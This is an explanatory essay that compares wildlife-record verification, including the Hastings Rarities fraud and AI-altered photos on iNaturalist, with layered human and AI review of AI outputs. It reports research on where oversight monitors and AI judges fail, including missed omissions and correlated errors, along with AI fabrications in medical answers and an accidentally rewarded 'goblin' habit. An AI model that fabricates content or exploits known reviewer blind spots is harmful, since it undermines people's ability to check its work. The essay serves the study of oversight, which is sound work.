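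Nobody could have seen this by examining one bird. A small flock of Black Larks might reach England once in a lifetime, so a reviewer had no strong reason to reject a report of one. The pattern was suspicious because reports this unlikely kept coming from one place and then stopped.

The comparison can't identify which records are false, though. If the less rare Hastings birds were all genuine and the usual proportions held, the rarest class should have had about 91 occurrences, so roughly 150 of its 243 look surplus. British Birds rejected everything on its list and invited people to argue for reinstating individual records.

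That was probably too sweeping. *A reassessment of issues surrounding the Hastings Rarities* (Morris, 2021) points out that the journal's own reply to critics, *The Hastings Rarities again* (1969), later conceded that up to about 250 of the specimens, or 46%, were likely to be genuine. If that is right, the clean-up may have caused up to 250 false rejections.

Morris also argues that fraud isn't the only explanation for the statistics. Hastings had good habitat, an established taxidermist with many suppliers, and rival collectors who were eager to publish. The collectors may not have bothered to publish the less rare birds, which would raise the share of published records in the rarest class. Nobody produced direct evidence that Bristow imported a bird, and a fraud would have needed suppliers on several continents who kept quiet for decades.

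These objections are reasonable and could explain much of the difference in the table. They explain the flocks less well, as Morris admits. Nelder claimed only that the figures needed a thorough investigation, which seems right. The work is hard to check because nobody can now find the full list of records that Nelder promised to deposit in Oxford.

The journal's editor, Harry Witherby, had tried a more direct test in 1916, after an issue reported six birds new to Britain, all from Hastings. He asked Bristow to show every bird to an independent expert, skin it in front of the expert, hand over the body on request, and supply the shooter's name and address. Bristow agreed, with some reservations about people who had shot birds illegally. In 1920 Witherby wrote that Bristow hadn't met the conditions once. The journal had largely stopped accepting the records, and within a few years they stopped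 coming in. This looks suspicious, although Bristow had said in early 1917 that the war was taking away the young men who shot birds.

Witherby's conditions were sensible because they concerned the bird's origin. Another expert opinion on its species would have added nothing.

### When software names the species

A claim can now come partly from a machine without anyone intending to deceive. When an iNaturalist user uploads a photograph, an image-recognition model suggests likely species, and a second model accounts for where each species lives. If the user picks a suggestion, it counts as their own identification. One other person's agreement may then be enough for the observation to reach Research Grade.

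iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* (2024) explains how staff test the models. For each large group, such as birds or plants, they take 1,000 Research Grade observations that the model has not seen and count how often its first choice matches the name the users agreed on. Information about location helps a lot, sometimes raising accuracy by as much as 20%. The models do better in North America and Europe than in Africa and South America, where they have fewer photographs to learn from.

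These tests measure the model, not how people use its suggestions. The suggestions may help a beginner who would have guessed badly, but they may also lead someone who would have named only the genus to accept a wrong species. iNaturalist could measure the effect by hiding the suggestions from a random half of willing users and asking experts to check the identifications from both halves.

Model suggestions can also make agreement between users weaker evidence that a name is correct. In the earlier example, when two independent people who were each right 85% of the time agreed on a name, it was wrong only 3% of the time. If both instead accept every suggestion from a model that is right 85% of the time, the site will record two matching votes on every photograph, but both votes will repeat the model's answer, and 15% of the agreed names will be wrong.

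General-purpose AI models are riskier for identifying species than software built for the task. Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, describes Gustavo Paez Salamanca's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 Research Grade photographs of vertebrates from Colombia. The model had no information beyond the photograph and the country, and it had to name a species every time. Its accuracy was 9.5% overall, 17% to 19% for mammals and reptiles, and below 5% for birds, fishes and amphibians.

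Forcing the model to answer turned every "I don't know" into an error, so we can't conclude that it would confidently misname nine animals in ten. But forcing an answer can't have lowered the number of right answers, and may have added a few lucky guesses. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better, though other systems in the study showed similar patterns. Species with few public photographs were especially difficult to identify.

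In the Colombian fieldwork that prompted the study, a general-purpose AI system identified a small marsupial as a species not known to live in the country, even though the system had the location. A range filter would easily catch that mistake, but it would miss a mix-up between two species that both live in the area.

### Will Merlin's detections go into eBird?

Merlin, the Cornell Lab's free bird identification app, lists the birds it recognizes through a phone's microphone. A birdwatcher can already copy a name from Merlin into an eBird checklist, and if they don't mention the app, the record looks to the reviewer like an ordinary human one.

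In July 2026 the Lab announced a closer connection between Merlin and eBird. Enviweb's *Birdsong data from Merlin ID app to help global biodiversity project* (2026), which carries a summary from the Guardian, says that eBird will automatically collect the species people detect with Merlin. The Lab's own description is a little vaguer. In TechRadar's *An update to the popular Merlin Bird ID app*, Jessie Barry of the Merlin project said upcoming features would improve the link to eBird, so that the Lab could use what people "hear" with Merlin to monitor bird populations. That could mean adding detections to the public records or keeping them as a separate dataset.

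It is also unclear what review the detections would get and whether the connection is working yet. The TechRadar article gives no start date and doesn't mention filters or reviewers.

Reviewing Merlin identifications could add a lot of work. People saved 1,239,329 of them during the February 2026 Great Backyard Bird Count, almost twice as many as the year before, according to its *2026 Final Results* (2026). They also submitted 467,696 eBird checklists, although each checklist usually covers several species. If eBird's filters flagged 6% of the Merlin identifications, about the usual rate for eBird records, reviewers would get about 74,000 extra records, which would take about 620 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

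Merlin has one big advantage over a birdwatcher's memory: it can keep the recording. A detection with a saved recording may be better evidence than most of what eBird holds. But a sound that Merlin misidentifies can also fool a reviewer. Merlin might well have misidentified the starling that imitated a pewee in the earlier example, too.

Software also repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do. Beginners vary in which birds they confuse, but every phone with the same version of Merlin could mistake one species' song for another's. If that happened in 1% of 200,000 recordings of a common bird, it would create 2,000 false records of the other species. Those records would come from many unconnected people, which usually makes a report more convincing.

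It would therefore make sense to label Merlin's detections permanently and keep their recordings. A scientist could then exclude the detections, or correct all the affected records if somebody discovered a systematic mistake.

### Can a machine approve records?

Some platforms let software approve records as well as suggest identifications. Observation.org, a recording site that began in the Netherlands, uses image recognition to approve some photographed records automatically.

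The main choice in such a system is the confidence threshold above which the software approves a record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site receives 10,000 photographs. At a moderate threshold, the software approves 7,000, of which 1% are wrong. At 30 seconds a record, this saves volunteers 58 hours, and the site accepts 70 mistakes. At a stricter threshold, the software approves 4,000, of which 0.2% are wrong. The site then accepts eight mistakes, but volunteers save 33 hours. A single threshold may work well for ladybirds and badly for small brown moths, so a site needs to measure errors separately for each group.

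If the observer got the name from the same software, the check would compare the model's answer with itself and would almost always find a match. An office that used one AI model both to write a report and to approve it could have the same problem.

In focus groups held by Lowe and colleagues, iRecord verifiers generally liked the idea of software that flags doubtful records and sorts the queue, but they wanted people to keep control of the final decision. Lowe and colleagues suggest a tool that would combine the photograph, place, date and recorder's experience to estimate how likely a record is to be correct. AI could also explain its suggestions and draft feedback to recorders, which might spare verifiers a lot of writing.

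This is still a proposal, so there are no error rates to judge it by. If verifiers never reach the bottom of the queue, the software's ordering in effect determines which records nobody checks. Using the recorder's experience could also put newcomers at the same disadvantage they already face with human verifiers. Verifiers could guard against both problems by checking a few random records from every part of the queue.

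A narrower tool may be safer. *The Creatures Born From Code* (Ryan, 2026) describes software that the Australian Wildlife Conservancy uses to sort photographs from automatic cameras into groups, which people then verify.

### Photographs that AI has changed

People faked specimens long before they could fake photographs. In the early 1700s a London collector received a yellow butterfly with blue spots on its wings, and it entered the scientific literature as a new species. As Ryan recounts, the entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius later looked at the specimen and realized that somebody had painted the spots on a common brimstone. He could examine it because the British Museum had kept it.

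AI makes false evidence much easier to produce, even by accident. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* describes a photograph that a user posted on iNaturalist. It appeared to show a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil, where nobody had ever recorded this North American species. The bird was actually an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool had added features of the blackbird.

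Alexander Lees of Manchester Metropolitan University and colleagues, including iNaturalist staff, used this case in a July 2026 commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They reproduced the effect by giving Google's Gemini a picture of an oriole and the same request. Gemini added a red patch to the wing, a change they thought might fool an expert or an identification model.

Lees and colleagues found several hundred suspect images on iNaturalist, the Cornell Lab's media archive and WikiAves, a Brazilian site. Lees thinks edited photographs are much more common than completely invented ones. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, co-author Tony Iwane of iNaturalist told the Guardian that most cases were probably not malicious. Somebody who only wants to remove a branch from a picture may not realize that the software has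 redrawn the bird behind it.

Complete fakes do turn up, though. Kris Anderson, a mantis specialist who has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist, noticed that a supposed dead leaf mantis from Malaysia had the wrong head, antennae and markings, and that no such insect exists. In November 2025 Lees spotted a fake willow tit on a Scottish birding site because its feet and beak were deformed. Most groups of species have few experts with that much knowledge, and newer image models may not leave such obvious clues.

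The cases people have caught may not be typical either. The blackbird stood out because it was thousands of kilometres out of range. If the tool had turned the oriole into another common Brazilian bird, the record would have been much less surprising, and perhaps nobody would have questioned it.

iNaturalist now has two flags for such images:

- **Fully AI-generated:** the site hides the image.
- **Over-manipulated by AI:** the observation drops to "casual" grade, which keeps it out of the research databases.

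It makes sense to treat them differently, because an over-edited photograph may still come from a real encounter with an animal, and the observer may be able to upload the original file.

Users have flagged about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images, or about one in 436,000. About 600 of the flagged images are in the first category. We can infer very little from these counts about how many altered images the site contains, because an image is counted only if somebody sees it, suspects it and knows about the flag. The total would be about 2,800 if users catch half of the altered images, and 140,000 if they catch one in a hundred. Some flags may also be mistaken. Many of the site's photographs are older than the editing tools, so the share of altered images among new uploads could be much higher.

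In the forum thread *AI edited vs AI generated images*, someone who has looked after an iNaturalist project for Surrey since 2019 reports seeing only a few observations that were clearly photographs of a screen, but adds that sophisticated fakes are getting harder to detect. Personal impressions like this don't settle how common fakes are.

A random audit would be better, but it would need to be large. If experts examined 10,000 random images and found no altered ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or 183,000 images across the site. The experts would also need more information than the picture. In iNaturalist's accuracy audits, validators were asked to name the species in a photograph, so one who saw the edited oriole might have correctly named the bird and confirmed a false record. The ornithologists in Hastings had the same problem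 with the freshly killed birds.

Lees and colleagues recommend using tools that authenticate images and check the data stored in the file, and teaching photographers what AI editing can do. Education seems especially useful if most of the damage is accidental. For important records, a reviewer could also ask for the unedited original and any other photographs from the same sequence. A determined forger could fake those too, but making them consistent with each other would take more work.

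### Mistakes that train the next model

Users of these platforms also supply the software's training data. iNaturalist trains its image model on users' photographs and regularly releases updated versions. Merlin learns sounds from recordings that people upload with their eBird checklists, and needs more than 100 good ones for each species, according to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Merlin Sound ID*.

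A mistake can therefore come back round:

1. The model suggests the wrong species for a beetle.
2. The observer accepts the suggestion, and a second user agrees.
3. The photograph joins the training data under the wrong name.
4. The next model learns that this is what the species looks like, and suggests the name more often.

A few scattered mistakes do little harm. iNaturalist trains its model on up to 1,000 photographs of a common species, and if 20 of those 1,000 have the wrong name, the other 980 will mostly outweigh them. Rare species with a common lookalike are more vulnerable. If 30 of the 100 accepted photographs of a rare beetle actually show the lookalike, the model has only 70 correct ones to outweigh them.

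iNaturalist's tests could miss this, because they count the model as correct when it agrees with the users. If the model copied the users' names for all 100 beetles, it would score 100%. A perfect identifier would score only 70%. iNaturalist reported in 2024 that its models' average accuracy was holding steady while it added about 1,000 species and other groups a month. That is impressive, but it doesn't rule out a problem of this kind, which would barely affect an average anyway.

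In a comment on iNaturalist's post, a user who has identified more than 2,000 records of the orchid *Spathoglottis plicata* says the model often gives that name to orchids that look quite different. The user suspects that the training photographs already contain a mixture of species. This is only one person's experience, and the model might make this mistake for another reason, such as similar backgrounds in the photographs.

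Altered photographs can quietly degrade identification tools, according to The Next Web's article, and Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* reports concern that they will mislead automated systems. If several people's editing tools redraw orioles with the same red patch, an identification model trained on those photographs could learn the patch as a feature of real birds.

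The loop can also reduce errors. When an expert corrects wrong names, the next model has better examples to learn from, and its suggestions may prevent many new mistakes. So a beetle specialist with an hour to spend may prevent more mistakes by checking the training photographs of a confusing species than by reviewing the newest records in the queue.

To find out whether the loop is making identifications more or less accurate, a platform needs test photographs that were identified independently of its users and software. The Montana and Dakotas bumblebees, which experts identified from specimens as well as photographs, show what such a set could look like. The platform would have to keep the test photographs out of its training data and add new ones from time to time, particularly of rare species and their lookalikes.

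## What happens when AI outputs are reviewed in layers?

The software that would sort iRecord's queue for verifiers is still a proposal, but researchers have built and tested several layered systems for checking AI outputs. Some use only AI models, while others end with review by a person.

### Passing a case up when the model is unsure

Chatbot developers often want to know which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people about a million pairs would take too long, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes selective evaluation, a method that lets the judging model decline to give a verdict. A cheap model judges each pair first, and its verdict counts only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model, which has its own threshold. If even the strongest model's confidence is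 too low, the pair gets no verdict.

The hard part is choosing the threshold. Suppose a developer wants verdicts that match the majority of people at least 90% of the time. The obvious rule, accepting any verdict in which the model has at least 90% confidence, does not reliably meet that target. When Jung and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 on pairs of summaries, it succeeded in only 42% of 1,000 runs, because models' confidence is higher than the rate at which people agree with their verdicts.

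Their method sets the threshold using examples that people have already judged:

1. Collect a few hundred pairs with known human preferences. The main tests used 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Among the pairs that reach it, count how often the model disagrees with people.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, to allow for a lucky sample.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat. Keep the last threshold before the upper limit exceeds the permitted rate.

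This gives a mathematical guarantee:

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here λ is the threshold, α is the permitted rate of disagreement, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a bad threshold. The tests set δ at 10%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 10%. At one threshold the model judges 200 of the 500 pairs and gets 12 wrong, or 6%. The upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold it judges 300 and gets 27 wrong, or 9%. This is still below α, but the upper limit is between 11% and 12%, so the procedure keeps the higher threshold.

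To measure the model's confidence better, the researchers showed it examples of how five people had judged other pairs, one person at a time, and averaged its answers. If the five answers disagree, confidence is low. The table gives the results for three models in sequence, ending with GPT-4.

| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Runs that met the target | 91% | 91% |
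| Pairs that got a verdict | 56% | 63% |
| Share of verdicts from GPT-4 | 44% | 18% |

When GPT-4 alone judged every chatbot pair, it never met either target. Whether the sequence saves money depends on the number of imitations per model. With one, it cost about a third less than a single GPT-4 judgement of every pair, but with five, it cost nearly three times as much and gave verdicts on only slightly more pairs.

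The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so if most people prefer a fluent wrong answer, a model that agrees with them counts as correct. It is also an average, like iNaturalist's 95%, and could hide a high error rate on an unusual subject. Finally, it depends on future cases resembling the examples, although the method still met its targets in over 90% of runs when the answers came from chatbots that were not in the examples.

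About four pairs in ten got no verdict. People also agreed with each other less often on these pairs (82%, versus 90% on the rest), so some may be matters of taste that an expert couldn't settle. The researchers didn't test what happens when people review these pairs.

How well a model flags its doubtful answers can matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for the first system and 29.6% for the second, so the first needed about a third more human review.

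### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a layered system for medical questions, modelled on how hospital staff refer cases to each other. Software reads the case, picks the roles the case needs, such as nurse, physician or cardiologist, and assigns each to one of three tiers. The AI agent in each role gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score and its reasons, and recommends whether to escalate the case.

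If any agent in a tier, or the tier as a group, recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier. The higher tier can accept the case or send it back with feedback. A final agent then reads everything and writes the answer. The software chooses all the roles at the start, so it can't add a cardiologist halfway through if a case turns out to involve the heart.

The researchers report that the system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62% on decisions about which patients to treat first, compared with 57% for the next best method. On a multiple-choice test it led by 92.0% to 91.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

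Removing the first tier did the most damage. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting the weakest there was less safe. These results favor the opposite order from most wildlife platforms, which save their experts for last. The first tier probably matters most because a case goes no further if that tier misses the problem. Jung and colleagues can start with a cheap model because they first measure when people agree with it. If people rarely do, the model passes nearly every case up to the next tier.

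Agents often asked for human review even when they were highly confident. When they asked with more than 90% confidence, they had mostly rated the risk as high or critical. Records committees similarly use species lists to decide which sightings need review. A system that escalated only when unsure would let through a confident answer about a dangerous drug dose.

In a small additional study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy on patient priorities from 40% to 60%. The 40% is well below the 62% in the main test, so the cases may have been harder, and the two results aren't directly comparable.

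Other medical systems send every case to a person. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI system called AMIE, which interviewed simulated patients by text but left all individual advice to a physician who reviewed the case later. The reviewing physicians preferred AMIE's work to that of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors working under the same restriction. The restriction may have put the human clinicians at a disadvantage, because they normally give advice during a consultation.

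*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a separate trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. Cardiologists usually spotted the fabrications, and those working with AMIE made fewer errors overall.

### How many mistakes do people catch?

Researchers can plant errors in AI outputs and count how many the reviewers notice. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos, then showed them an AI system's ratings and comments. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

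The reviewers caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to about 10% of the sound scores. Few moved their ratings towards the false ones, so missing an error didn't necessarily mean believing it. But a 10% false alarm rate would be a problem where errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, these reviewers would catch four or five and object to about 99 good ones.

In a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

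People can also give up a correct judgement because software gives a different answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
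|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. No real product was involved, and the errors were probably more frequent than a hospital would tolerate. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an output is harder to check, and the AI's explanations don't reliably help.

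In everyday practice, some reviewers correct AI outputs far more often than others. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. While 41% corrected nearly every note, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Those who corrected few notes may have had better software or read less carefully.

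There is less direct evidence on workload. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review which found that people defer to automation more when they have a lot to think about. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that better AI could make review harder, because inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also points out that higher volume can cancel out gains in accuracy. An agency that wrongly approves 2% of 1,000 applications makes 20 mistakes. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency makes 30.

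Some reviewers redo all the work, which may catch mistakes but saves no time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people asked to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests mostly started grading every test themselves.

### Can non-experts judge expert work?

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions before and after talking to an AI model. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's original answer was correct on exactly three of the four.

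The conversations raised non-experts' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. They found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, but ended up with the wrong answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it had been right. Some of these changes occurred because the model didn't always repeat its original answer.

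Showing people the model's arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The models were from 2023. If a model were right 95% of the time, a non-expert would have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that they might wrongly change.

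Debate may work better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, and human judges then chose between the statements.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| One AI adviser arguing for one statement | 51% | 49% |
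| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 46% | 65% |

The gains are encouraging, but random guessing would score 50%, so even 65% is a weak basis for approving expert work. Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The researchers also found that when panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. This is a good reason to collect votes before members talk, as some records committees do.

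The people AI helps most tend to be those least able to check its output. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of this benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

### What do AI reviewers miss?

AI reviewers can find many errors in technical work, but some find far more than others. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they often missed different errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and found detection rates ranging from almost zero to about 70%.

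Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the combined systems might also flag many sound passages. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They gave the models pairs of notes, one complete and one flawed, and recorded how often the models scored the flawed note lower, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The models did so in 79% to 94% of cases when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

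Rewording the instructions or taking a vote between models didn't solve this. Having the software list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. One version of this method caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. It still missed most of the incomplete notes, but it gives the reviewer something specific to look for. An office could do the same by listing what a report must cover before anyone reads it.

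A reviewer's approval is hard to interpret unless the system also records how much the reviewer checked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

### Volunteers who already review AI submissions

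Wikipedia's volunteers also review suspected AI-generated articles in layers. English Wikipedia bans such articles (IBTimes UK, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026), and a volunteer group formed in 2023 looks for them. According to the Taiwanese news article *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), volunteers look for typical signs of AI writing, then open the cited sources and check the editor's other recent contributions. They can take difficult cases to a public noticeboard, and administrators decide whether an article qualifies for speedy deletion.

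A high score from AI-detection software isn't enough for speedy deletion, because the software makes mistakes and people sometimes write in a style similar to AI's. Like an eBird flag, the score only helps volunteers decide which pages to check.

The source check matters most. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real German and French documents. Neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different organism. A reader who only confirmed that the sources existed would have approved the passage.

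Open-source software projects also receive large numbers of submissions. Anyone can propose a change to the code, known as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and 16% had human involvement. Some maintainers may have read a change without leaving a comment, so the true human share could be higher.

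Projects accept most AI-written pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found an acceptance rate of 83.8% for AI-written pull requests and 91.0% for human ones. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), acceptance rates averaged 67% for the AI agent Cursor and 66% for Claude, while Codex exceeded 80% for both new features and bug fixes. Like the acceptance rates of records committees, these rates don't measure accuracy. Many of the rejections in the 2025 study had nothing to do with code quality. In some cases, for example, somebody else had already made the change.

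*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed without comment most of the submissions they had labelled "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. When they did give a reason, it ranged from code that failed to build to simply looking AI-generated. Rejecting work without explanation saves maintainers time, but it gives honest contributors nothing to learn from.

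Many projects have also changed their rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a survey of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found AI policies in 118. Of these policies, 78% allow AI help, 51% require people to disclose it and 74% require human involvement. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) gives examples of stricter measures:

- Docusaurus asks contributors to get approval before submitting.
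- Kilo Code limits each contributor to three open pull requests.
- Apache Flink closes careless AI submissions without review.
- PocketBase has temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders.

These rules move some of the work from the maintainer to the contributor, as eBird does when it asks for details of an unusual sighting. A cap also doesn't require anyone to detect AI. But a newcomer with one good fix can't get it into PocketBase at all, which is a lot to give up for a shorter queue.

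### Proposals that need testing

Many published designs for layered review have little or no evidence behind them. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of AI accountability and found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring them, and often failed to say who reviews an output, what evidence reviewers use, and what power they have to overrule it.

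Sorting cases by risk is a common idea. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, proposes four levels: automatic completion, completion with spot checks, a pause for human approval, and a full stop. In a test on 11 medical insurance appeals, the system got 10 right and sent the one it got wrong to a person before the mistake took effect. That is a good start, but with so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%.

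In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose recording the thresholds that trigger human review and tracking how often cases cross them. A sudden rise could mean that the AI has got worse or that its tasks have changed. They have built the system but not yet tested it with users.

Reviewers also need a manageable number of cases. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, suggest that a strong model should check a weaker model's alarms before a person sees them, because false alarms can quickly overload reviewers. This should help if the strong model dismisses the false alarms and keeps the real ones, but they haven't tested this in a trial. An organisation could also cap the number of cases per reviewer and delay the remaining outputs instead of releasing them unread.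 None of these studies establishes what the cap should be.

Offices could also plant errors in routine work, much as astronomers mix images with known answers into their volunteers' queues. If an office plants 50 errors in a month's AI-written reports and a reviewer catches 40, the reviewer's detection rate is about 80%, with a plausible range of 66% to 90%. If the same reviewer also found 80 real errors, the reports probably contained about 100, and the reviewer missed about 20.

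This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. A reviewer can find a planted wrong figure by checking the source, but the AI may also leave out a paragraph that nobody thinks to look for. The office should therefore plant omissions as well, and keep a reliable list of everything it plants so that it can repair the reports before they go out.

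## Which findings carry over to AI outputs, and which do not?

An office could fairly easily copy the platforms' layers, with a filter for its AI-written reports, some reviewers, and a panel for the hard cases. Whether the copy would work as well depends on conditions that wildlife recording mostly meets without extra effort. People already know roughly where each species lives. Observers make different mistakes from one another and are mostly honest, and reviewers usually know more than beginners. One wrong record rarely does much harm, and records don't need to be checked the same day.

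### Is there a range map for AI outputs?

eBird's filter can flag a goose in July because birdwatchers have spent years recording where geese are in July. An answer to a new research question has no such history. A filter that flagged everything unusual would also flag the most valuable answers, since those tend to be unusual too.

But most AI outputs aren't new. An office that produces thousands of similar summaries can measure their base rate with an audit and keep a log of everything the system wrote. Johnston, Matechou and Dennis (2022), in *Outstanding challenges and future directions for biodiversity monitoring using citizen science data*, explain that isolated sightings are much harder to analyse than complete checklists, because they don't show where people looked for a species and failed to find it. The office's log is like a complete checklist because it includes the outputs nobody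 complained about as well as those that somebody did.

This seems right for routine work, although the measured rate can quickly go out of date. Johnston and colleagues sampled 2,000 eBird observers in New York State and found that, over 19 years, individuals recorded more species per hour, but the overall average fell because newcomers recorded fewer. When a company replaces its AI model, every output can come from the new model by the next day, so the office would have to measure its base rates again.

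### One mistake, many copies

OpenAI's models are a harmless example of how quickly a habit can spread. After the release of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in the models' answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other settings.

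OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) points out that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. A reviewer reading answers one at a time would have had little reason to reject any of them. The pattern in the Hastings bird records was also visible only to someone who looked at many records together.

Shared mistakes also make a second opinion less useful. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

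P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second checkers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose the first checker accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both checkers. If the first checker accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% pass both, ten times as many.

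The best current models are closer to the second case than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

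*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

It is unclear how much it helps to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more mistakes, and so do more accurate models. But across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for three models from Google. Adding five weaker models made the panel worth 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, yet its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of just GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% versus 93.3%). Changing the type of model may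 not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that chatbots and models built for making decisions erred in the same places.

People share mistakes too, like the beginners on iSpot who apparently did not know of the Green-veined White. A model's shared mistake is easier to deal with in one way, because a developer who finds it can correct the model and search all its past outputs for the same fault, whereas nobody can retrain every beginner. Until the mistake is found and corrected, extra votes from similar models provide much less protection than extra votes from independent people.

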